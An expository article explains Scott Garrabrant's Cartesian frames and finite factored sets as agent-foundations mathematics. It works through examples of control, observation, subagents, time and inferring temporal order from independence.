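# Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

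## The problem of embedded agency and the definition of a Cartesian frame

Scott Garrabrant published two mathematical formalisms, Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021. A Cartesian frame describes an agent (anything that makes choices) by the options open to it and what each option leads to. A finite factored set is a finite set with a way of writing it as a product of simpler parts, and Garrabrant uses that structure to work out what comes before what and what is independent of what. Both belong to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety in which researchers look for exact definitions of notions like "agent" and "choice".

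Filan (2021), in the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, introduced Garrabrant as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with a doctorate from UCLA, where he studied combinatorics. He stayed at MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, until the end of June 2024, when its Agent Foundations team left to continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that this kind of work would yield significant results in the time that rapid AI progress seemed to leave.

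Garrabrant presented Cartesian frames in a sequence of twelve blog posts, which began with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* on 22 October 2020 and ended with a post about time on 11 November. Finite factored sets followed on 23 May 2021. Garrabrant released a paper on each that September. The MaRDI portal's publication list, *Scott M. Garrabrant*, dates *Cartesian Frames* to the 22nd and *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* to the 23rd. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) is for philosophers and covers only a fragment of the sequence.

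### Agents inside the world they act on

The motivation goes back to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of what goes wrong when a theory of rational action has to cover an agent that is part of its own environment. The paper contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, and no screen or controller marks the boundary between her and the world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She can alter herself, for better or worse, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Embedded agency is the problem of describing agents like Emmy.

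Demski and Garrabrant divide the problem into decision theory, building world-models that fit inside the agent, delegating goals to a smarter successor, and preventing conflict among an agent's own parts. Decision theory matters most for what follows. Emmy's action is just another fact about the world, and she will take only one, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the others. Suppose she can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take the ten. The usual way to calculate what she would gain by taking the ten is to condition on that action, but its probability is zero, so P(B|A) = P(B and A)/P(A) becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

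AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a precise theory of agents like Alexei. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know at the start which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and rewards so far. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count more, and then picks the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, although every environment it considers is computable, so the agent has more computational power than its world. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind "dualistic".

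Hutter has since studied the weakness himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed a variant that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its incoming signals. They proved that even in an environment that only echoes each action back, the variant never becomes reliably confident of the echo for some sequences of actions. In the proof an adversary chooses the actions, and they do not know whether the variant's own policy would ever produce such a sequence. A normalized version of the predictor does learn deterministic environments. They are more impressed by reflective AIXI, an earlier MIRI construction that puts the agent and its possible environments on the same level of computability, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

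All of these variants keep AIXI's stream of inputs and outputs. Garrabrant instead set out to derive inputs, outputs and time from something simpler. He kept the split between agent and environment but treated it as one of many ways to describe the world. His slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) list Hutter's agent model, game theory and Judea Pearl's causal models as the three "conceptual parents".

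### The definition

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at whatever level of detail one has chosen. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of options for the environment, and · is a function that takes one option from each and returns a world in W. If both sets are finite, the frame fits in a matrix, with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option:

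| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| **a₂** | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |
| **a₃** | w₇ | w₈ | w₉ |

Here a₁ · e₂ = w₂, which means that if the agent picks a₁ and the environment is in state e₂, the resulting world is w₂. The same world may appear in several cells, and some worlds in W may not appear at all.

Decision theorists have long drawn tables like this. The unusual part is how little Garrabrant reads into the rows. He avoids the words "action" and "output" for the elements of A, and calls them possible ways the agent can choose to be. A row can stand for a single movement or for a policy covering a whole year. Nothing in the triple requires the agent to be an object that persists through time, or to have a channel through which signals come in. The columns can stand for the agent's uncertainty, or for the question of which game it is playing. And many different frames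 fit over one and the same W, each a different way of carving the world into a chooser and everything else. Hence the name: the split is Cartesian, as with Descartes' soul and body, but it is only a frame that someone has put over the world. (The name also alludes to the Cartesian product A × E.)

This is a partial answer to Emmy's predicament. The frame assumes the agent can choose freely among the rows, so it doesn't explain what choosing is for a creature made of the same stuff as its surroundings. But it does allow the boundary between agent and environment to be drawn in more than one way. With several frames over one W, one can ask how their agents are related, including when one is a subagent of another. This question can't be posed in AIXI, which has a single fixed boundary.

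### Chu spaces

Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which Michael Barr and his student Po-Hsiang Chu introduced in 1979. Parente (2024) recounts in *Properties Preserved by Classes of Chu Transforms* that Barr and Chu wanted examples of a certain kind of category, and that the construction turned out to fit much other mathematics. For example, a topological space becomes a Chu space if the rows are its points, the columns are its open sets, and each cell records whether the point lies in the set. In the 1990s Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman independently arrived at the same structure as a theory of how information flows.

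The triple was already standard, as were the maps between triples, the transpose, the ways of combining triples and the deletion of duplicates, all of which come up below. Garrabrant added the interpretation in terms of agency. He said he chose a new name because of this interpretation and because it emphasizes different mathematical questions, such as what an agent can control and which agents contain others.

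### Comparing frames

A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow. When several arrows combine, the grouping doesn't affect the result, and every object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged. The frames over a given W are the objects of a category called Chu(W), whose arrows are the morphisms between frames.

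Take two frames over W, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps agent options in C to agent options in D, and h maps environment options in D to environment options in C. An agent option a from C can be combined with an environment option f from D in two ways. One can translate a into D using g and evaluate the pair there, or translate f into C using h and evaluate the pair there. The equation, called the adjointness condition, guarantees that both give the same world.

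Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver. She can take the seaside road or the highway, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. The seaside road gets her there on time with a good view if it is sunny, on time without the view if it is cloudy, and late without the view if it rains. The highway is always fast. Then she discovers a country road, as fast as the highway, with a nice view in any weather. The entries are numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

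| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before the discovery, her frame has only the top two rows. There is a morphism from that smaller frame to the full one, in which g sends each old road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself. The condition holds in all six cases. For instance, the entry for the seaside road in the rain is 1 in both frames. There is no morphism the other way, because it would have to match the country road with some row of the smaller frame, and the smaller frame contains no 6.

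Garrabrant therefore reads a morphism from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This reading is loose because "strong" covers two different things, having more rows and facing fewer columns. For example, if the driver with two roads learns that it won't rain, there is a morphism from her old frame to the one without the rainy column. There is also a morphism back, which sends both roads to the highway and every kind of weather to "cloudy", so that both sides of the equation are always 5. So each frame's agent counts as at least as strong as the other's, even though the frames are different.

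Because the definition treats A and E alike, every frame has a dual, C*, which swaps the agent with the environment and so transposes the matrix. Two frames can also be combined into a new one. In the sum, C ⊕ D, the agent may pick any option from either frame, and the environment must have a response ready for both. In the tensor, C ⊗ D, the agent picks an option from each frame at once. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) illustrates this with a supervisor directing a mining robot and a drilling robot as a team. The symbols come from linear logic, which treats premises as resources that a proof uses up, and the operations on frames correspond exactly to operations in that logic.

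### Coarser worlds and duplicate rows

Whoever draws the frame chooses how much detail W contains, so we need a way to move between levels of detail. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with an old worry of the statistician Leonard Savage. People make decisions using a simplified picture of their situation, and there is no obvious guarantee that the best act in that picture is also the best in a fuller one.

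Their example is a snack. The worlds are apple, orange and chocolate, according to what the agent ends up eating. The agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment settles what is available:

| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

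Now suppose we care only about how much the agent enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. A function p maps each detailed world to its enjoyment level in the set {2, 3}. Applying p to every cell gives a frame over this coarser set, with top row 2, 2, 3, 3 and bottom row 2, 2, 2, 2.

The function p also sorts the original worlds into two groups, {apple, orange} and {chocolate}. This division is a partition, which means that the parts don't overlap and together include every element of the set. One can read a partition as a question about the elements, with one part for each answer. Here the question is how much the agent enjoys what it gets, and the coarse frame keeps the answer but not which fruit it gets.

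In the coarse frame the two fruit-only columns have become identical, and so have the two columns with chocolate. Deleting the duplicates leaves

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

This deletion of repeated rows and columns is called the biextensional collapse. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same up to relabelling. The detailed snack frame had no duplicate rows or columns until p removed the information about the fruit.

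Going back to the finer level is harder, since a 2 might have been an apple or an orange. In the formalism, the agent determines the coarse outcome and the environment determines the remaining details.

Most of the theory holds only up to biextensional equivalence. *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020) describes an agent, in a place that may have bears, that chooses whether to go for a walk or stay indoors and whether to think of green or red. If the worlds include the agent's thoughts, it has four different options. If they don't, the green and red rows for each action are identical, and only two different options remain. Garrabrant values the equivalence because it lets him be "less realist" about possible agents and possible environments. Two options then differ exactly when they lead to different worlds.

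### What an agent could do

The formalism uses the numbers in these examples only as labels for worlds. In the driver's case they do measure utility, but nothing in the definition of a frame or a morphism makes 7 better than 5, and the examples would work just as well with seven colours. Garrabrant is explicit that the theory is about what an agent could do, not what it does or ought to do. One may add utilities later.

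Cartesian frames also lack probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work how a probability measure over environments would interact with the rest of the formalism, and without one the formalism can't express that an agent maximizes expected utility. If the numbers in the driver example count as preferences, the country road beats the highway in any weather, 6 to 5. But the seaside road beats the country road only in the sun, so to choose between those two the driver needs to know how likely sun is.

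## Control, observation, subagents and time in a frame

A frame does not specify the agent's inputs or outputs, so Garrabrant had to recover both from the pattern of worlds in the matrix. He replaces outputs with the facts that the agent can choose to make true or false, and inputs with the facts on which the agent can make its choice depend. A fact is a property of the world, represented by the subset S of W that contains the worlds where it holds. For the property that woolly mammoths exist, S contains every world with mammoths in it.

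### What an agent controls

An agent can ensure a property S if some row of its matrix lies entirely inside S, and it can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S. Choosing such a row determines whether S holds whatever the environment does, so the agent doesn't need to know what the environment is doing. S is controllable if the agent can both ensure and prevent it.

Take an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. Write ur for the world with an umbrella and rain, ns for the world with no umbrella and sun, and so on:

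| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |

The top row guarantees an umbrella and the bottom row rules one out, so the agent controls only {ur, us} and its complement {nr, ns}. It does not control rain, {ur, nr}, because every row contains one rainy world and one sunny world.

Now let the agent look at the weather before it decides. It gains two options:

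| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | ur | us |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella only if it rains** | ur | ns |
| **umbrella only if it's sunny** | nr | us |

The agent now also controls {ur, ns}, the property that it carries an umbrella exactly when it rains, and the complement {nr, us}. The matrix doesn't distinguish basic actions from policies built out of them, and Garrabrant intended this. One could treat the first two rows as the actions and build the last two from them, or start from the last two and build "always carry an umbrella" by following the third row in the rain and the fourth in the sun. Similarly, he doesn't have to settle whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says, because if she can ensure S, she can also ensure everything that follows from S.

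If a meteor might also hit the Earth before the agent is born, the frame gains a third column, in which every row leads to the same world m. Any property the agent can ensure must now contain m, and any property it can prevent must exclude m, so there is no property it can both ensure and prevent, and it controls nothing. It can still ensure that either it carries an umbrella or the meteor strikes, but it can't prevent this, because a strike makes it true. Deleting the meteor column brings back all four controllable properties. Garrabrant calls deleting columns "assuming" and deleting rows "committing".

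These definitions give some support to reading a morphism (g, h) from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) shows that D's agent can then ensure everything that C's agent can. If row a of C lies inside S, then g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) is in S for every column f of D, so row g(a) of D lies inside S too. D's agent can also control everything that C's agent can.

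Garrabrant had also claimed that the agent of a sum, who picks an option from either of two frames, controls exactly what one or the other of the original agents controlled. Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample. In his example, W contains only x and y. One agent can ensure x but can't prevent it, and another can ensure y but can't prevent it, so neither controls anything. The sum's agent can ensure x or prevent it by ensuring y, and therefore controls x. Garrabrant deleted the claim, blaming "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs".

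### What an agent observes

An agent can observe S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that amounts to "if S then a₀, else a₁". In the matrix, this means some row a matches a₀ in every column where a itself leads to a world in S, and matches a₁ in every other column.

In the umbrella frame with four rows, the agent can observe rain because every pair of options has a conditional option among the rows. For "umbrella" and "no umbrella", for example, it is the third row. The frame with two rows lacks that row, and one missing conditional option is enough to make a property unobservable, so the agent cannot observe rain there.

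The definition has some odd results. After the meteor is added to the four-row frame, the agent can "observe" whether it strikes, even though the agent never exists in the world where it does. All the rows agree in that column, so every conditional policy is satisfied there automatically. A bystander with a single row, and a column for each of the four umbrella worlds, can observe every property and control none. Merging the original agent with the weather gives a frame with four rows and a single column. The merged agent controls every property that holds in some but not all of the four worlds, and it observes none of them. Garrabrant defends this result by arguing that in a theory of choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choice on. An agent with enough power could falsify the fact it was conditioning on.

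This last point underlies the theorem that no property is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option. Suppose S were both, and take any column e. Because S is controllable, there is a row a₀ entirely outside S and a row a₁ entirely inside it. Because S is observable, there is also a row a for the policy "if S then a₀, else a₁". If the world a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictions, so S cannot be both controllable and observable.

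- If it is, then a has to match a₀ in this column. But a₀ · e is outside S.
- If it isn't, then a has to match a₁ in this column. But a₁ · e is inside S.

Both answers contradict themselves, so there is no such row. (Without any columns the contradiction has nowhere to arise. An agent with at least one option then controls and observes everything, for no good reason.)

The proof needs only one column with worlds on both sides of S. So if S is observable, each column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it, and the environment alone determines whether S holds. The converse is false, because in the two-row umbrella frame the environment alone determines the weather, but the agent still can't observe it. The column condition also implies that an agent can ensure an observable property only if that property is inevitable. The row that ensures S puts a world from S in every column, so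 every column must lie inside S.

### Moving a choice across the boundary

By the end of the sequence, Garrabrant has eight equivalent definitions of observability. Some differ only in whether they specify how to construct the frames they mention. Under one definition, an agent that can observe S is equivalent to a pair of agents, one deciding what to do if S holds and the other what to do if it doesn't, with the environment determining which of them acts. The umbrella agent that sees the weather splits into a rainy-day agent and a sunny-day agent with two options each, which together have the four combinations in the table.

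Another definition relies on moving choices between the agent and the environment. Externalizing takes part of the agent's choice and gives it to the environment. In an example by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalize the first decision, the environment determines whether she cooks or eats out, and the remaining agent must choose a recipe for one case and a restaurant for the other. With three recipes and two restaurants, Alice originally had 3 + 2 = 5 options, and the new agent has 3 × 2 = 6, although it has less power.

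In general, externalizing starts with a partition of W, which represents a question about the world. Rows are grouped together if they lead to the same answer in every column. In the new frame, each environment option is a pair of a group and an old column, and each agent option is a rule that picks one row from every group. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a team of two, in which Player 1's move limits the team to one group of options and Player 2 has a response ready for every group. Internalizing is the same operation with agent and environment swapped, so one groups the columns and the agent takes over the choice of group.

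If the agent has at least one option, a property S is observable exactly when internalizing the question of whether S holds, and then externalizing it, gives back the original frame, up to duplicates. In the two-row umbrella frame, internalizing rain lets the agent choose the weather along with the umbrella, which gives four rows, ur, us, nr and ns, and a single column. Externalizing returns the weather to the environment but leaves the agent with one umbrella decision for rain and another for sun, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 options. The result is the four-row frame, so the agent in the two-row frame could not observe rain. Internalizing rain in the four-row frame produces eight rows, half of them duplicates. Removing the duplicates leaves the same single column as before, and externalizing leads back to the four-row frame, so the agent in that frame can observe rain.

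### Subagents

Garrabrant calls a frame C a subagent of a frame D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D. This covers two kinds of subagent. A football player is part of a team, and a person who has sworn off some option is, in a different sense, part of her earlier self, who could do all the same things and more. Garrabrant argues that the two are really one concept, partly because a single short definition covers both.

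The frame ⊥ belongs to an agent that picks the world. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a reference list for the sequence, draws it as a single column, j, with one row for each world. A morphism from C to ⊥ must send j to some column e of C, and the adjointness condition then forces g(a) to be a · e. The morphisms from C to ⊥ therefore correspond one-to-one with the columns of C. Such a morphism factors through D if it is the composite of a morphism from C to D and a morphism from D to ⊥, and the second of these corresponds to a column of D.

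The definition requires that for every column e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e. The adjointness condition then gives a · e = g(a) ⋆ f for every option a. If C is the player's frame and D is the team's, e describes everything outside the player's control. The function g describes how the teammates turn each of the player's options into something the whole team does, and f describes what the opponents and the referee do. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to a more intuitive one, in which the subagent plays a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options.

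An additive subagent faces the same columns as the larger agent but has fewer rows, like the driver from earlier if she promises never to take the country road. A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team whose options are pairs (x, y). The member chooses x, and y becomes part of the member's environment. Externalizing therefore always produces a multiplicative subagent.

Shah illustrates the multiplicative kind with a button that Alice and Bob can each press. The only two worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". As a team, Alice and Bob have one row for each world and a single column, so the team controls the button. For Alice alone, Bob is part of the environment:

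| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **Alice doesn't** | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that the button gets pressed, but she can't prevent it, so she controls nothing. The same goes for Bob. The team therefore controls something that neither of its members controls.

One cannot always rebuild the team from its members, either. Alice's frame records only that something in her environment might press the button, and Bob's frame records the same about his. Neither frame rules out a third person, Charlie, who might press it. Combining the two frames with the tensor gives a frame with a second column, in which the button gets pressed whatever Alice and Bob do. Garrabrant calls such columns "spurious environments" and introduces a variant of the tensor that can leave them out. The problem also goes away if the worlds record who pressed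 the button.

According to the decomposition theorem, every case of subagency combines the two kinds. C₀ is a subagent of C₁ exactly when there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. In the game where C₀'s agent helps to determine C₁'s option, there may be options that can never be produced, and deleting these from C₁ gives C₂. For example, if a group of children deciding between baseball and football settles on football, the football team is an additive subagent of the original group, and Alice, one of the players, is a multiplicative subagent of the team.

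A companion theorem makes the earlier description of strength precise. Up to duplicates, a morphism from C to D exists if and only if you can turn C into D by deleting columns and then adding rows.

Two different agents can be subagents of each other, so a subagent isn't always smaller. Suppose Alice can order cake, order pie or let Bob decide. She is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, which just picks a dessert. If she commits to not asking Bob, the two columns of her frame, one for each preference Bob might have, become identical. Her frame is then the same as the team's, so the team is also a subagent of Alice. Her original frame is still not equivalent to the team's.

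### Time

A single row can stand for years of activity. To describe an agent that acts and learns over time, Garrabrant takes each world in W to be a complete history and represents each moment by a partition of W. Two histories are in the same part if they agree up to that moment. At the start all histories are in one part, and the partitions become finer until each history is in its own part. Externalizing one of these partitions gives the frame of the agent from that moment on, with its earlier decisions moved into the environment.

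His example is a game in which two players produce a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. In Yosef's frame, Zoe has four possible strategies, because her digit may depend on his first one. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and, for each, four ways to pick the third:

| Yosef's first digit, then third | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first | Zoe reverses the first |
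|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy the second** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then reverse the second** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy the second** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| **1, then reverse the second** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

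Zoe's digit is not observable in this frame, even though Yosef can respond to it when he picks the third digit. The column where she copies Yosef contains both worlds with a 0 in the middle and worlds with a 1, and any such mix within a column rules out observation.

Externalizing the first digit divides the rows into two groups of four. The new agent chooses one row from each group, so it has 4 × 4 = 16 options. The new environment chooses a group and one of the four columns, which gives eight options, but half are duplicates. For instance, once the first digit is 0, it makes no difference whether Zoe picks 0 or copies it. The resulting frame is 16 by 4. Each column fixes the first two digits, and the rows are all the ways of making the third digit depend on them. Zoe's digit and the first digit are both observable in this frame, and Yosef no longer controls the first.

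In general, as the partitions become finer, the set of controllable properties can only shrink and the set of observable properties can only grow. The controllable set shrinks because each later agent is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier ones. If a member of a team can ensure S whatever the others do, the team can ensure S by having that member do so. For the observable set, suppose S was observable at the earlier moment. An option at the later moment is a rule that covers every way the earlier decisions might have gone. For each of those ways, the earlier frame provides the conditional option, and together these make up the conditional option for the later agent. Garrabrant compares time to a ritual in which one sacrifices control of the world for the ability to condition on it.

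Garrabrant prefers to model the passage of time with partitions, which keep every world and only draw more distinctions between them, rather than by deleting the worlds that the agent has ruled out. This fits an "updateless" view of decisions, in which an agent that observes something still considers the other possibilities. The agent becomes the part of itself whose choices make a difference only where that observation occurs.

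### What Garrabrant left open

Garrabrant ended the sequence with a list of directions for further work. He thought he had only begun to explore time, and that someone better at category theory could greatly improve the framework by rewriting it from scratch. He also suggested adding preferences.

Logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computations, is a harder problem. Someone who hasn't done the division may wonder whether 91 is prime, but 91 is 7 × 13, so there is no possible world where it is prime. A frame starts from a set of possible worlds, so it has no obvious way to represent this kind of doubt. Garrabrant called extending frames to logical uncertainty a major open problem.

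The last difficulty arises in a puzzle known as "agent simulates predictor", where an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and then has to choose. But its choice determines whether it receives the proof. The proof must also compress the agent's deliberation, or the agent couldn't follow it. Garrabrant wanted to be able to say that the agent's decision about how to respond comes before the proof in "logical time", even though the agent reads the proof first in ordinary time. The full proof would then not be a true input. He hoped that frames were a step towards treating inputs as a matter of degree, which might help with cases like this.

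## Finite factored sets and the derivation of time

Garrabrant was dissatisfied with frames almost as soon as he had finished them. He told Filan that frames still rely on two unanalyzed parts, the function that sends each pair of options to a world and the product A × E. He knew how to break down the function, since a function is a relation that satisfies certain conditions, but the product was harder. To call a set of pairs a product is to assume that one can change the agent's part and leave the environment's part alone, and he wanted to know what that assumption means. This question led him to finite factored sets.

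### Pearl's causal graphs

Garrabrant modeled the new theory on Judea Pearl's work on causality. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences, with no loops. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both make a lawn wet, and neither affects the other. They are then independent, but they become dependent once we know that the lawn is wet, because ruling out one makes the other more likely. A rule called d-separation lets us read all such independences off the graph. Pearl's method can also sometimes recover the direction of causation from statistics alone. Among graphs with just these three variables, for example, only the one with both arrows pointing at the lawn fits the pattern above.

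Garrabrant admires this but objects that somebody has to supply the variables first. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. Including every variable that can be defined on the set of outcomes might avoid this problem, but many of those variables are functions of one another, and Pearl's method of inference works poorly with such variables.

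The same weakness causes trouble with agents. An agent chooses based on its model of the consequences, and its choice then produces the consequences. If one variable stands for both the predicted and the actual consequences, the arrows form a loop. Garrabrant prefers to treat the prediction as a coarse copy of the outcome, with most of the detail missing. The coarse copy can come before the decision and the full outcome after it, so there is no loop. This requires a theory that can include both a variable and its coarse copy.

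### Factorizations

Garrabrant starts with a finite set S and treats each partition of it as a question about its elements. A factorization of S is a set of partitions, called factors, such that each way of choosing one part from every factor picks out exactly one element. Each factor must have more than one part. A finite factored set is S together with one factorization.

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations. One has a single factor that asks which number it is. The others combine two of these three questions:

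- Is the number small (0 or 1) or large (2 or 3)?
- Is it even or odd?
- Is it inner (1 or 2) or outer (0 or 3)?

For instance, "large" and "odd" together pick out 3. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations. One has a single factor, and each of the others corresponds to arranging the elements in a grid of two rows and three columns. There are 720 ways to fill the grid, but reordering the rows or columns gives the same factorization, which leaves 720/(2 × 6) = 60. A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, while a set of 24 has about 4.5 × 10²¹. Garrabrant was surprised that the sequence of these counts was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which had more than 300,000 others, and he added it in April 2021.

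### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. Let S be the eight possible results of tossing three coins a, b and c, with one factor for each coin. The history of "do the first two coins match?" is {a, b}, and the history of "do the last two match?" is {b, c}.

Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. A question X is before a question Y if Y's history contains X's history, and strictly before it if Y's history also contains other factors. So "is the first coin heads?" is strictly before "do the first two coins match?" and orthogonal to "do the last two match?". A coarser version of a question is never later than the question, because whatever determines the full answer also determines the coarse one.

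*Finite Factored Sets*, MIRI's transcript of Garrabrant's talk, applies these definitions to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells' starting states, the history of a cell's state after one step is a block of nine starting cells, and after two steps it is a block of 25. The cell's state after one step is therefore before its state after two. Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics, the regions of spacetime that could have affected a given event.

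Time is derived from the factorization. It can also be defined from orthogonality alone, since X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. The factors are best thought of as independent sources of randomness. If a variable Y depends partly on an earlier variable X, one factor goes into both, and another supplies whatever else goes into Y.

### The fundamental theorem

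Learning a fact can make two questions orthogonal or stop them from being orthogonal. Once we know coin b, whether coins a and b match depends only on a, and whether b and c match depends only on c, so the two questions become orthogonal. If we instead learn that a and b match, then a and b are no longer orthogonal, because each determines the other.

To capture both effects, Garrabrant defines the history of X given an event E as the smallest set of factors H that meets two conditions:

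1. Among the elements of E, the factors in H determine the answer to X.
2. If we take the values of the factors in H from one element of E and all other values from another, the result is still in E.

If E is the event that the first two coins match, H = {a} meets the first condition for the question "is coin a heads?". It fails the second, because combining a from heads-heads with b from tails-tails gives heads-tails, which doesn't match. The history of the question given E is therefore {a, b}, as is the history of b given E. X and Y are orthogonal given a question Z if, for each answer to Z, their histories given that answer share no factor.

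The fundamental theorem connects this with probability. A probability distribution on a factored set is one that makes the factors independent, as when we toss the three coins separately with any biases we like. According to the theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are conditionally independent given Z in every such distribution. In symbols,

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

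for all answers x, y and z.

The proof turns events into polynomials. With just the first two coins, the event that they match becomes a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, where the letters are the probabilities of each coin's two sides. If the equation above holds for all biases, it must be an identity between polynomials. Polynomials factor into irreducible ones in only one way, and Garrabrant uses this to show that the two histories can't overlap.

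### Inferring time from two bits

Let X and Z be independent bits that equal 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.1, and let Y = X xor Z, which is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they are the same. Someone who sees only X and Y finds these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| **X = 1** | 0.03 | 0.27 |

X and Y are dependent. Pearl's method cannot determine the causal relationship from these two variables alone, because X might influence Y, Y might influence X, or something else might influence both. But the observer can also compute X xor Y, which is Z. It equals 1 with probability 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.1. X and X xor Y are both 1 with probability 0.03, which is 0.3 × 0.1, so they are independent. Y and X xor Y are dependent, because they are both 1 with probability 0.07, and independence would require 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034.

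If we interpret the independence of X and Z as orthogonality, their histories share no factor. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of Z. None of X's factors is in Z's history, so all of them are in Y's, which means X is before Y. By the same argument, Z's history is contained in Y's. Z is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, which is in Y's history but not in X's. X is therefore strictly before Y.

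Garrabrant allows a model to be any finite factored set with a function from its elements to the four observed outcomes, so the model may contain hidden structure. He infers that X is before Y only if this holds in every model that fits the orthogonality facts.

Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, W, and requires hidden structure. In his model, one factor with three values sets W to 0, sets it to 1, or makes it copy Y. The underlying set has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 elements, but only eight outcomes are observable. From facts such as "X is orthogonal to W given Y", he proves that X is before Y and Y is before W.

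Garrabrant's inference depends heavily on the step from independence to orthogonality. A process in which Y comes first can produce the same table by setting Y to 1 with probability 0.34, then setting X to 1 with probability 1/22 if Y is 0 and 27/34 if Y is 1. In that process, X is independent of X xor Y only because the three probabilities happen to have the right values. Garrabrant rules this process out by assuming that independence is not a coincidence, and Pearl's method relies on the same kind of assumption.

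### Fair coins and envelopes

Such coincidences are easy to produce with fair coins. If X and Y are separate tosses of two fair coins, X is independent of X xor Y, so by the argument X should come before Y. But Y is also independent of X xor Y, so Y should come before X. No factored set fits, because X, Y and X xor Y are independent in pairs, which means no two of their histories can overlap. Since any two of the bits determine the third, the third's history would then have to be empty, as if the bit were constant.

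Garrabrant told Filan that his framework, like Pearl's, applies to probabilities "in general position", meaning without special coincidences. If the second coin comes up heads 51% of the time, X is no longer independent of X xor Y. One can also check for such coincidences by treating every independence in the data as orthogonality and seeing whether the results contradict each other, as they do when both coins are fair.

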